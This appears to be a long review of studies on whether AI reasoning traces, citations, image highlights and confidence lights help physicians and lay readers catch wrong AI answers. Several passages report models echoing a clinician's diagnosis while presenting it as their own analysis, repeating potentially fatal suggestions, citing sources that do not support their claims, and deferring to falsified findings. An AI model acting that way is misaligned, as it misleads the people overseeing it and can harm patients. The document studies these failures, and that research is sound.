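In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing a trace raised readers' acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones about the same. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and so create false trust. By the study's own measure of false trust, shown in the last column, readers did somewhat better with a trace than with no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false-trust figure for the group with no explanation to its limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population.

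A fall in that measure doesn't show that traces protected anyone, though, because accepting more right answers is enough to lower it. A safeguard has to lower the figures in the middle column, and the trace did not. The result counts against visible reasoning as a way of catching errors, but for a milder reason than the paper gives.

People were best at spotting wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against each answer. Palod and colleagues compare this format to a peer review that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses, and call it the only one that really helped people tell right from wrong. But people judged 60.4% of answers accurately with this format, the same share as with a raw trace. They were just more sceptical of all answers, including right ones. That is still useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as is often the case with a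 dangerous drug.

The 6- or 7-point advantage over no explanation could easily be due to chance, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. A real advantage is still plausible, because an argument against amoxicillin might include the allergy that a one-sided trace leaves out. Showing an alternative answer on its own may not be enough to help readers catch errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers became more accurate when the model was right but did not improve meaningfully when it was wrong.

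These participants knew far less about the problems than specialists know about their own field. They were more like a family doctor reading a trace about a rare heart rhythm, who can follow the argument but can't tell whether it is correct. When participants said they immediately knew an answer, their judgments were accurate 80% of the time with no explanation, 64% with a trace and 79% with a summary. These groups were probably small because the problems were so hard, and the pattern is too erratic to predict how an expert would do.

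### An explanation that refutes its own answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer.

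Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

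Some readers evidently did the sum, but about seven in ten still gave an answer that the text showed was wrong. Park's readers did better with contradictions, perhaps because they had to answer a question about errors, while Kim's only had to answer the factual question. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison rests on three questions that differed from the others in ways besides consistency.

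Physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues rejected a few agentic traces that left such a conflict unresolved, but nobody knows how many conflicts they missed.

### Law-school questions, where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report the best result for explanations. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four wrongly. Twenty students saw only its answers, and another twenty saw both its answers and its explanations.

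When an answer was wrong, students who saw only the answers rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time. With explanations, they did so 47.5% of the time. They also agreed with right answers more often, 89.2% of the time instead of 62.5%. Their total score was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. With explanations by human experts, which helped less, they corrected 36.2% of wrong answers.

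This contradicts any general claim that explanations only persuade. But the evidence is thin, because the recovery rates come from just four questions, with 80 judgements per group (22 recoveries without explanations, 38 with them). Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the result of their recovery test is unclear. A rough calculation that treats all the judgements as independent suggests that chance would rarely produce a gap this large. However, earlier work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, the source of the expert explanations, found that explanations raised agreement with an AI whether it was right or wrong.

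The same team found no benefit on visual puzzles, where people work out which shape completes a pattern. Participants who read a written explanation recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any format, although the differences between formats could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing the explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made the students more confident.

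Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation helps more when the problem is also written. A reader can compare a sentence of the explanation with a sentence of the question and see that one doesn't follow from the other. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate the words back into shapes. However, the experiments used different models, which could also explain the difference.

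If the suggestion is right, doctors should find a trace about a written history easier to check than one about a scan. A claim that the patient has no lung disease is easy to compare with a chart that lists asthma. A description of small waves on an ECG is harder to match to the tracing, and a doctor who can do that well may not need the description.

### Fluency taken as accuracy

Kim's participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations for right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers scored 5.51. Khanna and colleagues assumed the same pattern in their model of persuasion. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when the answer was wrong. 65.3% wanted to ask one if they saw the answer alone, compared with 27.6% if they saw an explanation.

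Palod's results also suggest this. Participants rated whether each trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The published figures imply that they accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they called the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't. They gave the rating after judging the answer, though, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

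Park and colleagues varied only one part of fluency directly, which was tone. They rewrote the same reasoning with hedging words like "might" and "possibly", or confident ones like "clearly" and "definitely". Readers reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed reasoning, so they seem to include the intact reasoning too, and part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

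Kim and colleagues note that surface features sway people most when they lack time or knowledge. Physicians have the knowledge, at least in their own field, so good prose about a familiar disease should sway them less. But they are often short of time, and none of these studies tested whether expertise still protects a reader in a hurry.

### Checking the verdict before the steps

Many readers seem to look at the conclusion first and examine the reasoning only if they dislike the conclusion. Park and colleagues' data are relevant because they paired half the cases with a verdict that matched the benchmark's label and the other half with the opposite verdict.

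| Reasoning shown | Reported an error, matching verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the verdict was one that most would reject, but they didn't get better at telling flawed reasoning from intact reasoning. Reports rose by 23 points for intact reasoning, about as much as for flawed reasoning. Their suspicion was understandable, though, because an argument that ends in a bad moral verdict probably does contain a mistake somewhere, even if the researchers classed it as intact.

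Physicians very likely do this as well. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis just as readily when its explanation contained a mistake. The habit is efficient for a busy doctor, since a flawed argument for the right treatment does the patient no immediate harm. It fails when the doctor and the model make the same mistake, such as choosing adenosine for the asthma patient.

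### The cost of reading

Skipping the reasoning can also be a sensible use of time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people engage with explanations selectively. Explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

Checking traces quickly becomes unattractive as a model improves, because each error takes longer to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong in one case in 20, and that reading a trace carefully takes three minutes and catches half of the errors. A doctor then has to read 40 traces on average to catch one error, which takes two hours. If the model improves to one error in 100 cases, catching one takes ten hours. A doctor who stops reading the traces isn't careless by any ordinary standard, but will miss the errors that remain.

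Readers seem to catch more errors when the reasoning is easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people detected 73.5% of the errors in ordinary step-by-step mathematics solutions, and between 80.6% and 85.6% when they could work through the same kind of solution interactively. They were also a few seconds faster with the interactive versions. Differences in pay may explain some of the disagreement between the other experiments. Cohen's students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, roughly ten times what Palod's participants earned for a correct judgement.

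This mechanism probably applies to physicians more than the other mechanisms do, because it depends more on time than on knowledge. Expertise makes checking faster, since a cardiologist can check a claim about verapamil from memory, and possible harm to a patient is a much stronger reason to check than a small payment. But a doctor who opens every guideline cited in a long agentic trace may spend more time on the trace than on the patient.

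### Reading a trace as a mind at work

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, propose that the form of a trace encourages readers to defer to the system. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person thinking, so readers treat the system as something that can weigh evidence. In the paper's account, this resemblance makes deference possible, but readers must also believe that the system knows more than they do, since people don't defer to everyone who can think.

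The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment, but other studies support parts of it. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people, nine of whom took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partly true account of how it had reached its answers. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), by Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, a chatbot displayed a few lines of "thinking" for five seconds before it gave personal advice. Participants saw the chatbot as competent and trustworthy when those lines stressed expertise and evidence, even though they contained no reasoning about the problem. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a study of 115 people, a model's apparent competence affected trust but its apparent sharing of emotions did not. That fits the theoretical paper's emphasis on perceived knowledge, although the model's warmth also affected trust.

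Other results fit less well with the idea that a trace convinces readers by looking like a mind at work. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief rationale did not reliably make an AI assistant seem more intelligent to 270 Reddit users. Palod's participants called the raw trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer only 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for an argument another model wrote afterwards. If the idea were right, the raw trace should have been the most convincing, but a long and messy trace may just be hard to follow.

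Lack and colleagues treat deference as dependent on the person and the task. They cite the skin-disease study by Xu, Hu and colleagues, in which wrong advice misled lay people more than physicians. Lack and colleagues also describe a study in which some participants noticed that an AI's explanation conflicted with established medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants had found the error but took it as a sign of their own ignorance, so a trace that was easier to read would not have helped them.

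## Citations and tool outputs as evidence

A reader who suspects that the model's answer is better than their own can't confirm this from the model's reasoning alone, but a guideline passage might settle the question because someone else wrote it. Agentic systems provide such outside evidence. In the study by Yan and colleagues, cited literature was the physicians' most common reason for trust, but the study did not show whether the citations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

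The closest test so far is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, in which Chanda, Wies and colleagues showed 46 physicians answers from an agentic system for skin disease, along with the passages it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose, but when the system was wrong and they thought a citation supported its answer, they usually gave up their own correct answer.

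### How CORA finds its evidence

The system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches a fixed library instead of the web. For the questions the physicians answered, the library was 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook, cut into passages.

1. A language model plans the search. It chooses which texts to search and decides whether to split the question into two or three narrower ones.
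2. The search returns the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
3. The model judges whether these passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes down what is missing.
4. It rewrites the query to fill that gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
5. A ranking program picks the ten best passages. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, reads them and returns the letter of one answer option, with a list of the passages it used.

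CORA has less freedom than o3 had in ChatGPT because its only tool is this search, which it always uses, though it decides what to look for and when to stop. The physicians didn't see those decisions. They saw the chosen answer and the cited passages, with no argument connecting them, so the experiment tests citations rather than a visible reasoning trace.

Searching did little to improve the model's accuracy on this kind of question. Across 2,207 multiple-choice questions, CORA's search raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for Llama 4 and 0.3 points for GPT-5. The gains were larger, at 10.9 and 3.4 points, on case reports published after the models were trained. Llama 4 could therefore have answered nearly as many of the physician study's questions correctly without searching, and the search mainly added text for a physician to check.

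Chanda and colleagues drew these questions only from the 45.5% of the original 4,855 for which CORA rated its evidence sufficient within three rounds. Doctors in a clinic would also ask about things the library doesn't cover well.

### What the physicians did with it

The 46 physicians worked in dermatology across 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. They were told to rate this separately from whether they believed the answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

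The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage and withheld the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than its source's reputation. In practice, doctors do consider the source. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that references gave them a sense of security, and one used the search service Perplexity because it shows its sources.

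| Physician's first answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they overturned, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than alone.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where only one of CORA and the physician was right at first, and split them by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

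| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Adding up each column gives relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{93+17}{121+50}=\frac{110}{171}=64.3\%\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{8+23}{23+25}=\frac{31}{48}=64.6\%$$

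The right-hand column implies that physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, but the earlier table shows 23 right answers overturned. The paper doesn't explain the other six. If its counts are complete, in those six cases CORA and the physician both had the right answer, and the physician then switched to a wrong one, as some of the ear clinicians did.

The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians did worse with its help than CORA did alone. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than over-reliance. A hospital would still worry about the 17, because in those cases the patient would have been better off if the doctor had never seen the advice.

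### A weak signal that physicians treated as a strong one

The physicians' ratings did help somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the disagreements in the table, they found a supportive citation for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Among 192 questions with ratings from three physicians each, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of the three saw support and 65.8% of the rest. That works out to 24 wrong answers, including 11 that most of the physicians thought a citation supported.

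Physicians relied on supportive citations more than was justified. After judging a citation supportive, they switched to CORA's answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and abandoned their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where it was wrong. The difference between these rates could be due to chance, so these physicians showed little ability to tell good advice from bad once they had accepted a citation.

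When physicians saw no support, they mostly kept their own answers. This protected them from CORA's mistakes, but they also missed 33 of 50 possible corrections. Their 92% resistance to wrong advice is less impressive than it looks, because CORA was right in two-thirds of these disagreements.

### How a relevant passage can back a wrong answer

Suppose a system like CORA recommends adenosine for the patient with asthma, and cites a guideline passage that gives adenosine as the first-line treatment for a regular, narrow-complex tachycardia. The passage is real and covers her heart rhythm, so a doctor asked whether it contains enough information to support the answer could reasonably say yes. But the passage gives a rule for most patients with this rhythm, and this patient's airways may tighten if she receives the drug. To establish the answer, the evidence would have to show that adenosine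 is safe for someone like her.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. The adenosine passage exists and supports the claim about first-line treatment, but it is inadequate for this patient. A doctor who finds the sentence in the guideline has done some real checking and may feel entitled to stop there.

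The same thing can happen with an exam question. A passage that says a cream works for rosacea shows that it is a treatment, but not that it is the best of five options. The highlighting could also make this mistake easier to make. Llama 4 Scout marked the relevant sentences without knowing which option CORA had chosen, a sensible precaution against bias. But it could only mark what was in the passage, and a warning about asthma might be in a different chapter.

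A cited passage can truly support an answer that the exam key rejects, because guidelines go out of date and contradict each other, and exam keys are occasionally wrong. Chanda and colleagues' claim that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers is therefore too strong. In some of the 15 cases where a physician gave up a right answer after finding a supportive citation, the physician may have read the source correctly.

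### Did the citations change anyone's mind?

Physicians resisted wrong answers in 92% of one set of decisions and in 34.8% of another, where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. The physicians' own ratings determined which set each decision belonged to. The paper's abstract says that resistance "fell from 92% to 34.8%", but no individual physician's resistance fell.

They also gave the ratings after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer will tend to read the passage as supporting it, while those sure of a different answer will look for what the passage leaves out, so the ratings may partly reflect whether the physician had already been persuaded. Physicians may also have been less certain from the start on the questions where the passages looked convincing. Either effect could produce the pattern in the table even if the citations had no influence.

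The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so we can't tell how many physicians would have switched anyway. The samples are also small, at 23 and 25 decisions. The difference between 35% and 92% is too large to attribute to chance, but if three of the 23 decisions had gone the other way, the 35% would be 22% or 48%.

The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some corrections might have come from a second look. Few seem to have, since all 110 corrections were in cases where CORA had the right answer. In another 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and the physician corrected none of them. CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged some corrections, but if a second look alone fixed many mistakes, physicians should have corrected at least a few of the 44.

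The study gives good evidence that physicians using an agentic system's citations still accept wrong answers, but only suggestive evidence that the citations cause this. To test whether they do, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradicting evidence, or no evidence.

### Sources that contradict the answer

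One experiment did randomise sources and found that they helped. Kim and colleagues had members of the public answer factual questions, and added three web links to some of the AI's answers.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

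Links alone raised participants' agreement with the AI's right answers and lowered their agreement with its wrong ones. Participants opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time, so most of them seem not to have read the sources. But 45 wrote afterwards that they had gone against the AI when the linked sources contradicted it.

The links in Kim and colleagues' study could contradict the AI's answer because they came from a search engine. Kim and colleagues found that the links were relevant and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so a participant who opened one could discover the mistake. In CORA, the model that chose the answer also chose which passages to list as its basis, so it was unlikely to list one that supported a different answer. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, though the participants and tasks also differed.

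If that explanation is right, the value of a search as a check depends on whether it could have turned up evidence against the answer and whether the reader would then see that evidence. The agentic model's search for the dangers of adenosine in asthma could have contradicted its tentative choice of drug. A list of passages that a model picks to justify a finished answer is a much weaker check, even if each passage is accurate.

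Some of the reassurance that citations provide doesn't depend on their content. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers included citations, even ones the researchers had picked at random.

### How often medical citations support their claims

Recent audits find that medical AI now usually cites real sources, but that the sources often don't support the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models 222 clinical questions, gave them the relevant sections of four American guidelines, and required an exact quotation for every claim. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and another language model judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim.

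| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims at least partly supported | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, from 12 weeks, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation confirms the drug, the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention 12 weeks. The timing may well be right, but a busy doctor who sees the other three details confirmed could easily assume the quotation confirms it too.

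Most of Claude Opus 5's claims had a basis in the guidelines, despite its low figure. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections it had read, they found enough of the missing evidence to raise the supported share to 85.1%. Usually the quotation was too short, and the claim was supported elsewhere in the text. That is reassuring about the advice, but less useful to a doctor who sees only the quotation. The questions also favoured the models, because the researchers had another language model write them from the guidelines, which were therefore sure to contain the answers.

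Citations are less reliable on the open web. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. After correcting for their automatic checker's strictness, they estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of cited statements, give or take about 12 points. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

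Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with criteria written by physicians, and found that overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mainly from its training, or write the answer first and then look for matching citations. They could not test this, but CORA's search also added little to what Llama 4 could answer without it.

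People's citations are imperfect too. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to check the references in clinical guidelines, and it judged that the source strongly supported the statement in 24.4% of cases and partly supported it in another 29.8%. This audit and the chatbot audits used different checkers and definitions, so their numbers can't show whether guidelines or chatbots cite more accurately. But a physician who checks an AI's claim against a guideline may still be relying on a statement that its cited source doesn't fully support.

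### Judging sources by how the answer reads

Physicians like being able to check an AI's sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that links each statement to a preview of the guideline text. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and preferred UroBot for trust. They had good reason, since 28% of ChatGPT's citations were out of date or did not exist. UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% versus 50%), so some of the preference may have been for better advice. These ratings and preferences don't show whether the previews helped the urologists reject UroBot's wrong recommendations.

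Doctors also seem to differ on what counts as verifiable. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared how OpenEvidence and three general models answered questions from the physicians' own specialties. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, physicians' agreement on which answer was easier to verify was 9%, compared with 23% to 38% for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

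In the main analysis, the physicians saw the text of each answer without its citations. They still rated the quality of the sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure. They must have inferred source quality from the writing, perhaps from trials or guidelines named in an answer, though OpenEvidence may really have had the best sources.

### Image highlights

An image highlight is a kind of citation to the scan, marking the region that supposedly justifies the finding. Physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues often gave highlights as a reason for trust. Most experiments on highlights use heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. An agentic model that crops or enlarges part of a scan produces something different, so the results below may not fully apply to such models.

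*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations from medical imaging AI. Highlights were more often linked to better opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, showing similar example images or medical concepts the AI had detected was associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions.

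Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that physicians reading chest X-rays trusted explanations tied to the specific image more than general ones, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. Chanda and colleagues summarise this as physicians deferring faster to the AI's diagnoses, right or wrong. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful the physicians found the AI, so they seem not to have noticed that it influenced them. Physicians can't easily correct for relying on a highlighted part of an image if they don't know they are doing it.

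Experts don't automatically accept the regions an AI highlights. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heat map 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly only 22.2% of the time. But the quality of a heat map doesn't prove whether the diagnosis is right.

A highlight has much the same limit as an on-topic source. A coloured patch over a shadow in the lung shows the radiologist where to look, but not whether the shadow is a tumour or an infection. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes this problem in cancer staging, where the AI must find each tumour and then combine the findings into a stage. Highlights let radiologists catch mistakes about individual tumours, but not in how the AI worked out the stage from them.

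### Calculator scores and other tool results

The only figures on calculators come from Yan and colleagues, who named a calculator as the main reason for trust in 11 cases. No experiment has tested whether a displayed score helps physicians reject a wrong recommendation or makes them accept one.

A calculator should be the easiest tool to check if the display shows what the model entered. A common pneumonia score gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Suppose a 70-year-old's urea is high and the model enters it as normal. The calculator adds the points correctly but returns 1 instead of 2, which can mean the patient is treated at home instead of in hospital. A doctor who sees the five inputs can find the mistake in seconds, but one who sees only "score: 1, low risk" has no way to detect it.

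An experiment outside medicine suggests that showing the steps behind a result can help people recognize wrong claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), online participants read a chatbot's claims about a dataset. They rated wrong claims as less accurate when the claims linked to the analysis steps and results behind them than when the claims came with program code or no explanation. The researchers think the steps were easier to read than code. Participants only rated accuracy and had no decision of their own to keep or change.

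The model must also accept a false tool result before it reaches the physician. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports a pilot test in which AI agents committed to a reading of a medical image and then received a false finding. When the finding was presented as a tool's output, the weakest of four models changed its reading 83.3% of the time and the strongest 7.7%. When the same words were presented as prose attributed to a source, even the strongest model changed its reading 76.9% of the time. The percentages are consistent with fewer than 20 cases per model, and the researchers can't tell whether the attribution or the format caused the difference. If the result holds up, a wrong sentence in a colleague's report could mislead a strong model more easily than a faulty program could, and the physician would then see the colleague's mistake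 repeated as the model's own finding.

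## Ways to make reliance follow correctness

A physician who can't tell a sound citation or calculator score from a misleading one needs another way to know when to refuse the advice. A good remedy would lead physicians to accept wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. Two obvious remedies fall short. Planted errors still lowered physicians' scores after AI training, and giving general readers arguments for and against each answer made them more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones.

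### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues gave physicians a direct estimate of how far to trust each piece of advice. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so no agentic system worked on the cases. They deliberately included a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

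One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average confidence of three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

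- **Red:** the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets.
- **Orange:** the average is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 80%. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and the third at 20%, the average is 70% and the light is red. If the third model rates it at 60%, the average rises to 83% and the light is orange. A single model that detects a mistake can therefore turn the light red only by giving a very low rating. The threshold is also lower for a less accurate AI, so a system with a test accuracy of 60% would get an orange light for an average rating of 65%.

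Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best result so far for a remedy tested by giving physicians planted errors, but the trial's abstract reports only one score for all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians did about 15 points better on those. They could also have gained more on those cases and lost some of it by doubting sound advice. Because physicians saw both cues together, it is unclear whether the reminder or the light caused the improvement.

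### When the raters make the same mistake

Planted errors are a favourable test for the light, because the rating models had not necessarily made the same mistakes and could catch them by identifying the right diagnosis. In ordinary use, ChatGPT would make the errors itself. GPT-5.1 would then be rating its own answer, and the other two models might be wrong in the same way because they were trained on much of the same medical text.

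Suppose each of the three models misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), but if they always miss the same errors, the figure is 20%. In the asthma patient's case, all three models might rate adenosine highly because it is the standard treatment, and her doctor would see an orange light beside a dangerous recommendation. A doctor who had learned to trust the light might check less carefully than without it.

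A fairer test would use errors the model made on its own, not ones the researchers introduced. It would measure how often the light was red for those errors, and what physicians did when it wasn't red.

Software can also hide doubtful advice instead of marking it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach with clinicians. Hiding advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that were present. This may be because hiding doubtful advice also hides some correct advice.

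### Consulting the AI before or after

Physicians could also protect their judgement by forming a view before they see the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions but no additional training. After the physician and the AI had each analysed the case, the AI could list where they agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

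Physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Two other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources, such as UpToDate or Google | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their own answer, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
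| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with either order than with ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it later (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This doesn't make it safer to consult the AI first. The AI scored 12 points higher than the physicians without it, so anything that made them follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians anchored on the AI's answer when it came first, and they don't report results separately for the cases the AI got wrong.

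Asking for the physician's answer first lets researchers see the harm. In the group that answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Researchers can't make the same count for the other group, because those physicians never recorded what they would have done alone.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared two ways of using an agentic system called PULSE, though with only 11 physicians. Five specialists took turns with the AI in a serial workflow, while three other specialists and three residents used it alongside their own work on the case. The second group agreed with the AI less often and was no less accurate. This group may have been better at spotting the AI's mistakes, but lower agreement can also come from rejecting good advice, and the two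 groups differed in seniority.

### Agreement from a model that has seen the diagnosis

Forming a view first creates a new problem if the physician then shares that view with the AI, because the AI may repeat it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the AI had answered first.

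In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models, in 21 versions with different amounts of reasoning. Each model saw the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with a poor list that left out the correct diagnosis and suggested harmful steps. The models had no tools and were again told not to copy the clinician.

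The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain probably came from copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The poor list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 attempts.

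The model presents the borrowed diagnosis as the result of its own analysis, so a physician can easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

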